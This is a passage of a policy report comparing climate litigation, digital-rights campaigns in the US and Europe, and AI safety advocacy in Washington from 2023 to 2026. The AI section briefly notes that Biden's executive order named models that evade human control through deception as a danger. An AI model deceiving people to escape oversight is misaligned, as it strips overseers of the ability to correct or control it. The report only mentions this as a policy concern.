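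Lawsuits work for either party. Republican attorneys general and coal companies sued over Obama's power plant rule, and in 2022 the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation from coal to other sources.

Most of the movement's American wins depended on existing federal statutes. The Clean Water Act gave citizens the right to sue polluters. The Clean Air Act placed a duty on the EPA that the petitioners in *Massachusetts v. EPA* could sue to enforce, and it gave California its exemption. The attorneys general mostly defended rules that agencies had made under such laws. Only the state carbon laws did not depend on a federal statute.

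Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. No statute orders an agency to limit what AI models may do, so a safety group cannot ask a judge to make one do so. California's AI law, passed in 2025, rests on the state's ordinary powers and would have no special exemption if federal law capped how strict state AI rules could be.

### Shell and ExxonMobil

On 26 May 2021 campaigners won against two of the world's largest oil companies without using an environmental statute. In the Netherlands, Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, had sued Shell with six other organisations and more than 17,000 citizens. The district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. The order also covered customers' emissions, which make up most of the total because they include the fuel that drivers burn. The judges based it on the duty of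 care in the Dutch civil code, a general obligation not to harm others by careless conduct, and used human rights law and climate science to decide what that duty required of Shell.

The Hague appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions, but found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which a single company must cut them. Shell was already on course to cut the emissions from its own operations. The court also reasoned that if Shell sold its customers less fuel, other companies would sell it to them instead. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

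The order bound Shell from the day of the ruling, even during the appeal, but it is hard to find a change in conduct that it caused. In 2023 Shell dropped a plan to reduce its oil output each year and said it would keep production steady until 2030. It had also moved its headquarters from The Hague to London, though it cited tax and a simpler share structure as the reasons.

At ExxonMobil's annual meeting, Engine No. 1, a new investment fund with about 0.02 per cent of the shares, put up rival candidates for the board and won three of the twelve seats. It argued that Exxon was spending badly and had no credible plan for a world that burned less oil. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020, which made the argument more persuasive to the big index funds that own much of the company. Large public pension funds that had long pressed the company on climate also backed the challengers.

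Disappointing returns motivated many of the votes, so climate advocacy deserves only part of the credit for this result. Exxon's conduct also changed only modestly. In 2022 it set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes emissions from the fuel it sells. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

In January 2024 Exxon went to court itself, suing two investors, the American firm Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, over their shareholder proposal for faster emissions cuts. A company that wants to leave a proposal off the ballot normally asks the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, but Exxon went straight to a federal judge in Texas. The investors withdrew the proposal within two weeks, but Exxon continued the case. The judge dismissed it in June 2024, after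 Arjuna had promised not to file a similar proposal again. Exxon never won a ruling on the proposal itself, but it had shown other small investors that they could be sued for filing one.

### Suits that asked judges to set climate policy

In 2004 eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power companies that together produced a quarter of the American power sector's carbon dioxide. The plaintiffs relied on the federal common law of public nuisance, which judges had developed for pollution that crosses state lines. They wanted a judge to cap each company's emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade.

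In *American Electric Power Co. v. Connecticut* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the federal claim without a dissent. The justices held that Congress had left it to the EPA to decide whether and how to limit these emissions, which displaced judge-made federal law even if the agency did nothing. They added that an expert agency was better equipped than a judge to weigh energy needs against environmental harm. A writer at the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out that the 2007 victory had made this defeat almost inevitable by establishing that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. The lack of a comparable AI statute therefore has one advantage for people who sue AI companies, since no federal scheme displaces their claims.

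*Juliana v. United States* failed for a different reason. In 2015, 21 young people claimed that the federal government's support for fossil fuels violated a constitutional right to a stable climate. An appeals court dismissed the case 2–1 in 2020. The majority accepted that the government had long known of the danger, but said a court could not design and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. The Supreme Court declined to revive the case in 2025.

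The 2011 ruling had left open whether people could sue under state law. Nearly 60 state and local governments have sued energy companies over climate damage since 2017, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). The governments usually ask for money rather than a cap on emissions, and many accuse the companies of deceiving the public, as the states had accused the cigarette companies. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018. Critics say the payments Boulder wants are an indirect carbon tax, according to the National Constitution Center's *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court’s next term*. Colorado's supreme court let the suit go ahead in May 2025, reasoning that it concerned deception and fuel production and did not try to regulate emissions directly.

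The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal, which the Trump administration supports, on 5 October 2026. The companies argue that both the Constitution and the Clean Air Act bar a state court from awarding damages for worldwide emissions. Drugmand (2026) reported in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that several justices doubted the constitutional argument. Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported it, and Chief Justice John Roberts observed that people may often sue at home over harm from conduct elsewhere. But Brett Kavanaugh thought Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on pollution that crosses state lines. The EPA's recent decision to disavow its authority over greenhouse gases came up only briefly.

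The justices may not reach these questions. They normally review state cases only after a final judgment, and Boulder's case has not gone to trial. Exxon's lawyer conceded under questioning from Sonia Sotomayor that the companies' only injury so far was the cost of defending themselves. Samuel Alito, who owns oil company shares, has recused himself, so the Court could also split four to four. That would leave the Colorado ruling in place without settling the questions for other states.

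The Supreme Court had not ruled by early December 2026. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* expects a decision by mid-2027. The ruling could also affect the "climate superfund" laws that some states have passed to charge fossil fuel companies for adaptation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority*. In September 2026, Republicans in Congress introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from climate suits altogether.

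## Digital rights groups from 2000 to 2024: European privacy law, state statutes and web standards

Digital rights groups campaign for privacy, free speech and open access on the internet. The best known in the United States are the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which also works on many other issues. Unlike environmental groups, they had no strong federal statutes to enforce in court, because Congress has passed privacy laws only for particular kinds of data, such as medical records and information about young children.

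### How far Washington was closed

In May 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a general law on online privacy. The next year the agency's new chairman, appointed by George W. Bush, dropped the request. Congress came closest to passing such a law in 2022, when a House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the floor, partly because Californian politicians, including the House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would override their state's stronger law.

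Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, so many people harmed by online content have had no claim against the platform. The EFF and the ACLU nevertheless side with the companies in defending it, since a website that could be sued over any post would probably delete a lot of lawful speech.

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some of it or charging for better treatment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strong rules in 2015, under Barack Obama, and repealed them in December 2017, under Donald Trump, by three votes to two. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million of the 22 million public comments on the repeal were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, and one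 college student who supported net neutrality produced 7.7 million.

Digital rights groups found it easier to stop a federal bill than to get one passed. In January 2012 Wikipedia and thousands of other websites blacked out their pages for a day in protest against two copyright bills, and Congress shelved both.

### Illinois and the right to sue over a face scan

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008 with little public attention. Pay By Touch, whose fingerprint scanners let shoppers pay in local stores, had gone bankrupt, and people feared that its creditors would sell the fingerprints. The ACLU of Illinois promoted the bill. The law requires companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, and to publish a schedule for destroying the data.

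Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue. The law, as published on the Illinois General Assembly website, sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are higher. The winner can also recover legal fees and get a court order. Fixed sums matter because few people can put a price on the loss of a face scan. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, according to the Illinois State Bar Association. The case involved a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass.

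In 2011 Facebook began scanning users' photos to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015. Facebook offered $550 million in January 2020, but Inquirer's *Facebook to pay $650 million settlement over US privacy dispute* reports that the judge found the sum insufficient. In February 2021 the judge approved $650 million, which Courthouse News called one of the largest privacy settlements in American history. TheWrap's *Facebook Reaches $650 Million Settlement in Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports 1,571,608 claims by mid-December 2020, and each claimant was due at least $345.

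Facebook would have avoided the settlement if it could, but the amount was small for the company, less than three days of its 2020 revenue. About 6.9 million people were eligible, so at $1,000 each Facebook had risked paying nearly $7 billion.

There is also good evidence that Facebook changed its conduct. It stopped suggesting tags in 2019, after the Illinois lawsuit, according to DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system*. The settlement then required it to turn face recognition off by default and delete the scans of Illinois users who did not consent. In November 2021 Facebook shut the system down worldwide and deleted the faceprints of more than a billion people, as O'Brien and Ortutay (2021) reported in *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data*. More than a third of its daily users had opted in to the feature.

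Besides the lawsuit, Facebook faced a lot of bad press about face recognition and a 2019 FTC order that required consent for it. But when Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, announced a new trial of the technology in October 2024 to catch fake advertisements that used celebrities' faces, it left out Illinois, Texas, Britain and the European Union. Sony likewise does not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognises faces, in Illinois.

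The second big case concerned Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photos from the internet so that customers could identify a stranger from a picture. The ACLU sued in 2020 with Chicago groups that work with survivors of sexual exploitation, sex workers and Latina women. According to the ACLU, the consent order of May 2022 permanently bars Clearview from giving most private businesses in the United States access to its database. The order also barred it from serving any customer in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Clearview had already promised in 2020 to drop private customers, but in response to another suit under the same law.

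The order did not affect Clearview's main market. Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business* reports that the company could still sell to police forces elsewhere, and that an EFF lawyer called for a ban on government use as well. EPIC's *Clearview AI Banned From Selling Facial Recognition Database Access to Companies* (2022) mentions thousands of pages of documents about federal immigration authorities' use of Clearview and similar systems.

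### The Schrems cases

European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if the data will be protected there about as well as in Europe. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency collected data from American internet companies, including Facebook. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Facebook because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. The regulator rejected the complaint as "frivolous", according to noyb, the campaign group that Schrems later founded.

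Schrems went to court, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, under which American companies certified that they protected European data. In 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield. EPIC took part in that case as an amicus, an outside party that advises the court. Facebook fell back on a standard contract in which the American recipient of the data promises to protect it. But a contract between two companies does not bind the National Security Agency, and according to Fortune (2023), the 2020 ruling undermined this option too.

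The transfers went on for another three years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2023) proposed to suspend them without a fine, but four of the 47 other European regulators insisted on one. A board of all the regulators settled the dispute, and in May 2023 the commission fined Meta €1.2 billion. It was the largest fine so far under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law the EU had applied since 2018. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that Meta had until 12 October to suspend the transfers and that in practice the decision applied only to Meta.

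In July 2023 a third transatlantic agreement took effect, so the transfers never stopped. The litigation had cost more than €10 million, according to noyb. Meta is still appealing against the fine, and Newman (2026), in *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*, reported in February that the Court of Justice had cleared the way for the appeal.

Schrems's wins changed American surveillance rules more than they changed Meta. To secure the third agreement, Joe Biden ordered in 2022 that intelligence agencies limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. EPIC and its allies had wanted tighter limits on surveillance for years, and a European court helped bring some about.

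The agreement may not last. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). But in 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against the independence of the FTC, which enforces American companies' promises under the agreement. Schrems announced a new lawsuit (Rath 2026, *Datentransfers in die USA*). In November, officials on both sides still thought the agreement was safe (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

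### Slow regulators

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, before Snowden's disclosures. The disclosures and digital rights groups later helped it survive heavy lobbying by technology companies. The regulation allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but regulators seldom impose them and often wait years to collect them.

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculated from official statistics that 1.3 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and only 0.26 per cent in Ireland, where most of the large technology companies have their European headquarters. The group campaigns for tougher enforcement, and many complaints are minor, so a low rate doesn't prove neglect. The sums collected are harder to excuse. Ireland imposed €4.04 billion in fines over six years and had received about €20 million of it by January 2026, according to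 The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Companies had challenged most of the large fines in court.

Decisions can take as long as the appeals. In 2018 a man complained that Facebook would not give him his personal data. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) shows that the decision was still a draft eight years later, with a possible fine of up to €430 million.

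The EU's own rights agency, FRA, blames weak enforcement on a lack of resources. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees. According to Agence Europe's summary of its report, it found that European regulators' budgets had doubled between 2016 and 2022, and that the board of regulators had overturned 75 per cent of Ireland's decisions in European cases, demanding tougher measures. This suggests that the Irish regulator was unwilling to act as well as short of staff.

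### Did European rules spread worldwide?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the European version of the California effect. Google and Facebook seemed to confirm the idea in 2018 when they applied their new privacy policies to users worldwide.

They were exceptions, according to Frankenreiter, who scored the privacy policies of 150 American websites against nine GDPR requirements in *Cost-Based California Effects*. By October 2018, 52 websites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only ten did so for Americans. Small websites were less likely than large ones to have a single policy, even though they can least afford to run two systems, which is evidence against cost as the reason for having one. Frankenreiter suggests that some companies wanted to win users' trust or to persuade American politicians that no new law was needed.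 Companies with a uniform policy could still treat users differently. Facebook, for example, turned on face recognition automatically only for users outside Europe.

*Catching Spills*, an NYU Law study by Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, reached a more hopeful conclusion. It found that 75 per cent of the 177 companies studied used identical privacy policies for Americans and Europeans. Companies with an office in Europe were the most likely to offer Americans GDPR-style protections. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because a single policy can give people in different countries different rights. In 2019, for example, Airbnb changed its policy to say that users could have all their data deleted "in certain jurisdictions".

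A test of what websites do is better evidence than the promises in their policies. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), Yu, Yin and Zimmeck visited 525 popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted connections to companies that track users. Visits from Germany and Spain connected to 50.5 per cent fewer trackers on average than visits from the other eight countries. About 28 per cent of the websites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. European law has therefore changed what websites do a lot in Europe and much less elsewhere.

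### Copy protection at the World Wide Web Consortium

The World Wide Web Consortium writes technical standards for the web. Its members include browser makers, media companies, universities and non-profit groups. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for browsers to play copy-protected video. The EFF joined the consortium in 2013 to oppose the proposal.

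The EFF worried mainly about a 1998 American copyright law that can make it illegal to break a digital lock even for a lawful purpose, such as finding a security flaw or adapting a film for blind viewers. When it could not stop the standard, it proposed as a compromise that members promise not to use this law against people with lawful purposes. The consortium's leaders refused to require the promise. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and the consortium's director, approved the standard in July 2017. The EFF and its allies forced the first appeal in the consortium's history. They lost in September by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, and the EFF resigned from the consortium the same day.

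The campaign produced no constraints. Winning might not have changed much, since the main browsers already supported the system and Netflix was using it. Browser makers can ignore a standard they dislike or agree on one among themselves.

Do Not Track, a browser signal that let users ask websites not to follow them around the web, also failed at the consortium. Members argued from 2011 about what a website had to do when it received the signal, most websites ignored it, and the working group closed in January 2019. Privacy advocates launched a similar signal, the Global Privacy Control, in 2020, and this time California's privacy rules required companies to obey it.

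### California's privacy and net neutrality laws

California passed its privacy law in June 2018 because a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had paid for a privacy ballot measure. AdExchanger reported that the campaign had collected 625,000 signatures and needed 366,000 valid ones. Companies disliked the measure because it would have let consumers sue over a wide range of violations and would have been hard for the legislature to amend once voters had passed it. Mactaggart offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day he could do so. Both chambers passed one unanimously that day, and the governor signed it within hours.

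The law gives Californians the right to see and delete the data that companies hold on them and to refuse its sale, but they can sue only over certain data breaches. Digital rights groups thought it too weak. It brought some disclosure at considerable cost. A study for the attorney general's office estimated that initial compliance would cost businesses up to $55 billion in total. The penalties were much smaller. In the first settlement, in August 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million, partly for ignoring the Global Privacy Control.

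Yu and colleagues found that California and Australia had the most tracking of the ten places they tested. Both allow companies to track people until they object, while European law requires consent first. California's rule therefore changes little for the many people who never object.

California's net neutrality law had a clearer effect. When the FCC repealed the federal rules, it also tried to bar states from making their own. A California Assembly committee stripped out the strongest parts of the state's bill, but legislators restored them after the EFF and other groups mobilised their supporters. California passed the law in September 2018, and the Trump administration sued the same day.

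In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but struck down its ban on state rules. The judges saw no basis for the FCC to stop states from regulating broadband this way, because it had given up its own power to do so. Biden's administration dropped the federal lawsuit against California's net neutrality law, another appeals court rejected the industry's challenge in January 2022, and the broadband companies gave up the case that May.

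AT&T had let its mobile customers watch its own video service, HBO Max, without using up their data allowance, a practice that California's net neutrality law prohibits. In March 2021 it ended such offers nationwide, citing the law and saying that it could not confine the change to one state. Customers lost a benefit, as opponents of the law had warned, but the law had changed the company's conduct. The FCC restored the federal rules in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, but California's law remained in force.

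### Private suits and enforcement by officials

Texas is the best comparison with Illinois. Its 2009 biometric law also requires companies to get consent, but only the attorney general can sue. No attorney general did so until February 2022, a year after the Illinois settlement, when Ken Paxton sued Meta over the same photo-tagging system. Meta paid $1.4 billion in 2024, about $50 for each resident of Texas. That is almost the same as in Illinois, but the money went to the state rather than to the people whose faces Facebook had scanned. Officials can therefore win as much per resident as private plaintiffs, but in Texas they took 13 years to bring a case, and private lawyers had already shown that one could succeed.

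Private suits have their own drawbacks. Many defendants in Illinois were ordinary employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, holding that every scan counted as a separate violation. A worker who clocked in and out on 250 days in one year could then claim at least $500,000. White Castle said it might owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to damages for one violation, as Benesch's *Illinois Amends Biometric Information Privacy Act to Reign in Liquidated Damages* (2024) explains.

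Such sums made other states wary. By the end of 2024, 19 states had passed general privacy laws, and none let people sue over ordinary violations. Vermont's legislature approved a bill that would have let them, but the governor vetoed it in June 2024, citing the risk of lawsuits.

European law lets groups such as noyb file complaints on behalf of individuals. By noyb's count, its own cases led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in GDPR fines from 2018 to 2023. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board told the Belgian authority to assess a complaint it had dismissed because noyb was behind it, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*. But regulators still decide how fast to act and how much to fine.

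The effect of a fine also depends on whether the regulator can collect it. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview about €90 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview, which had no office in Europe, called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The Illinois order was enforceable because Clearview had agreed to its terms and an American judge could punish the company for breaking them.

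## Washington opens to AI safety groups in 2023 and closes in 2025

AI safety groups gained an audience in Washington within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, asked a Senate panel to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Altman as a signatory, along with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman.

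Fortune (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted to pass a bipartisan AI law within a year. He held nine closed-door forums for senators in autumn 2023. More than 65 senators came to the first, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer's first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators*. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios", and Schumer began by asking his 17 guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had called for a pause in AI training, noticed that nearly everyone who answered zero had a financial interest in AI. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) recorded that, apart from the four senators who hosted the series, only two attended any part of that session.

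In May 2024 Schumer and his co-hosts published a roadmap in which they asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left the lawmaking to committees. Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models in 2024 or 2025.

### The executive order and the AI Safety Institute

On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can bind companies only where a statute allows it. To bind companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government mobilise industry for national defence.

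The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most capable models report three things:

- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and how the company guarded them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm

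Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach the 10^26 threshold. The dangers listed in the order included models that help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. The order gave officials no power to stop a release.

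The department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models. In September it proposed to make them report every quarter, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). Officials also wanted to know whether defence contractors had the AI they needed. The department took comments until 11 October and never issued a final rule.

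The survey briefly constrained companies by forcing them to disclose information to officials. The answers were confidential, and outsiders cannot tell whether any company handled a model differently because of the survey. In *What We Do*, Encode, a youth-founded advocacy group, lists contributions to the order among its achievements. But the White House was already moving in that direction, and in July 2023 it had persuaded seven companies to promise safety tests.

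In November 2023 the administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary standards. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

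The institute was vulnerable because no statute supported it. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the Commerce Department could change its scope or abolish it without asking Congress. It also had only $10 million for its first year. In October 2024 a technology trade association and an advocacy group organised a letter from more than 60 organisations asking congressional leaders to write the institute into law (ITI and ARI, 2024). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed alongside the safety groups, perhaps because the institute could test their models but not block them. Committees in both chambers had approved bills to do this, including a House bill co-led by Lieu, but neither became law.

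### The advocates and their money

The groups that worry most about catastrophe are young, and a few people who made fortunes in technology pay for much of their work. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 asking companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities, according to its *Finances*. It refuses money from AI companies. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is its largest donor by far but has no role in its decisions. He has since distanced himself from its political work, warning that large campaigns on AI safety could backfire or lead to authoritarian outcomes, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*.

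The Center for AI Safety has a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which presents AI mainly as a matter of national security and American leadership. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, takes money from foundations and the Future of Life Institute but not from corporations or executives at top AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) appeared in 2023. According to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, its co-founder, the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, was funding it himself at the time. ARI later received $3 million over two years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

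Coefficient Giving spent about $400 million on AI safety in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimates in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that advocacy gets less than 3 per cent of the field's money.

EPIC, the ACLU and Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, worked on other issues before they took up AI. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), EPIC still defines its mission as securing the right to privacy. It treats AI as one more way for governments and companies to watch and judge people. Foundations and individual donors support it, and it has also received leftover money from privacy settlements.

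The older and newer groups agree that companies should have to disclose more and that Congress should not override state laws. Public Knowledge signed the letter on the AI Safety Institute, though EPIC and the ACLU did not. The older and newer groups disagree about which harms come first. At Schumer's doomsday forum, Okezue Bell, president of the youth group Fidutam, argued that discrimination and disinformation could grow into larger dangers. At the national security forum later that day, the ACLU objected that AI safeguards exempted military and intelligence agencies. Safety groups would find it awkward to take up that complaint while asking those same agencies to treat AI as a threat.

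The alliance has since become broader and looser. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck all endorsed a declaration on AI policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

### What closed in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order and nearly 80 other Biden measures on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That removed the basis for the reporting duty, and the quarterly rule went no further. In February JD Vance, the vice president, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

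On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission, a change the Center for AI Policy had warned of. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and its mission no longer mentioned loss of human control. It would also study rival countries' AI and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies.

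Advocates disagreed about how much this mattered. Chris MacKenzie wrote for ARI, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, that the core mission continued under a new name. Paulo Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competition. MacKenzie was right about the testing. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and by May 2026 had signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the government no longer had any plan to turn tests into rules, as Carvao argued.

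The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed that agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal funds, and that the Federal Trade Commission review Biden-era investigations that might burden AI innovation. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. But it called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Groups focused on discrimination therefore lost more than groups focused on catastrophic risks, which kept some of what they wanted.

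Industry lobbying was already growing before Trump returned to office. OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Its backers promised more than $100 million. It discloses its donors, who include the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, but it also funds a non-profit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to. The main campaign group on the other side, Public First Action, doesn't disclose its donors either, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized it for this.

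Voters had not asked for the change. More than 70 per cent of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*).

Rulemaking on frontier models stopped in 2025, and so did enforcement, because the reporting duty was the only federal requirement written for those models. Other enforcement continued where children were involved, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected young users of companion chatbots. Advocates lost most of their influence over the White House but could still get meetings in Congress. Encode says it helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed by Trump in May 2025, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. Republicans were also divided over whether to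 override state AI laws (Whittaker, 2025, *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*).

### Did the closing send advocates to the states?

AI safety advocates went to California while the White House was as receptive to them as it had ever been, so their turn to the states did not simply follow Washington's closing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a frontier-model bill that a state senator introduced in February 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) shows that the federal testing agreements came while the bill was still before the legislature. In the same period, Encode was lobbying Congress and testifying before state legislatures.

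Congress's failure to pass lasting legislation is a better explanation. Officials met advocates and the White House adopted some of their ideas, but without lasting laws, Washington was only partly open even in 2024 by this report's definition. Eisinger found the most protest in cities with similarly mixed access.

The Center for AI Policy is the best counterexample to the turn away from Washington, since it stayed there. Its director argued that only Congress could both overrule the largest companies and make a lasting decision. The group held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025* predicted that Republican control of the whole government would make action in Congress more likely. The group shut down that year for lack of money. A former employee blames hiring mistakes as well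 as funders who prefer research, and admits that nobody really knows what the group achieved. Pralle saw similar loyalty among Canadian forest campaigners, who grew attached to familiar venues.

Washington's closing may still have affected how much state work advocates did, and where. In January 2026 Encode and another non-profit, the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, and they spent nearly $50,000 there by mid-March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). They also backed bills in Utah and Tennessee. All three states have Republican governments, and all three bills required AI companies to publish safety plans. Supporters of such laws said the federal government was moving too slowly, while the Secure AI Project said state politicians had been coming to it. Both explanations could be true,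 and neither depends on Trump having revoked Biden's order.

The advocates' allies did not give up on Washington either. Anton Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) predicted deadlock until the November 2026 midterm elections, then a short chance to pass a federal law before candidates began campaigning for the 2028 presidential nominations. Leicht advised safety advocates to play defence until the midterms and meanwhile prepare proposals tied to what voters already cared about, such as child safety, because he expected negotiators to discard a separate measure on frontier models. He was too pessimistic about the White House, which began to take more interest in testing in May 2026.

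Leicht also thought that Democrats in Congress had little reason to hurry. California had passed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, and New York had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. He doubted that Democrats expected any federal bill to give them more than those two laws already did.

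## State legislatures from 2024 to 2026: frontier AI laws in California and New York

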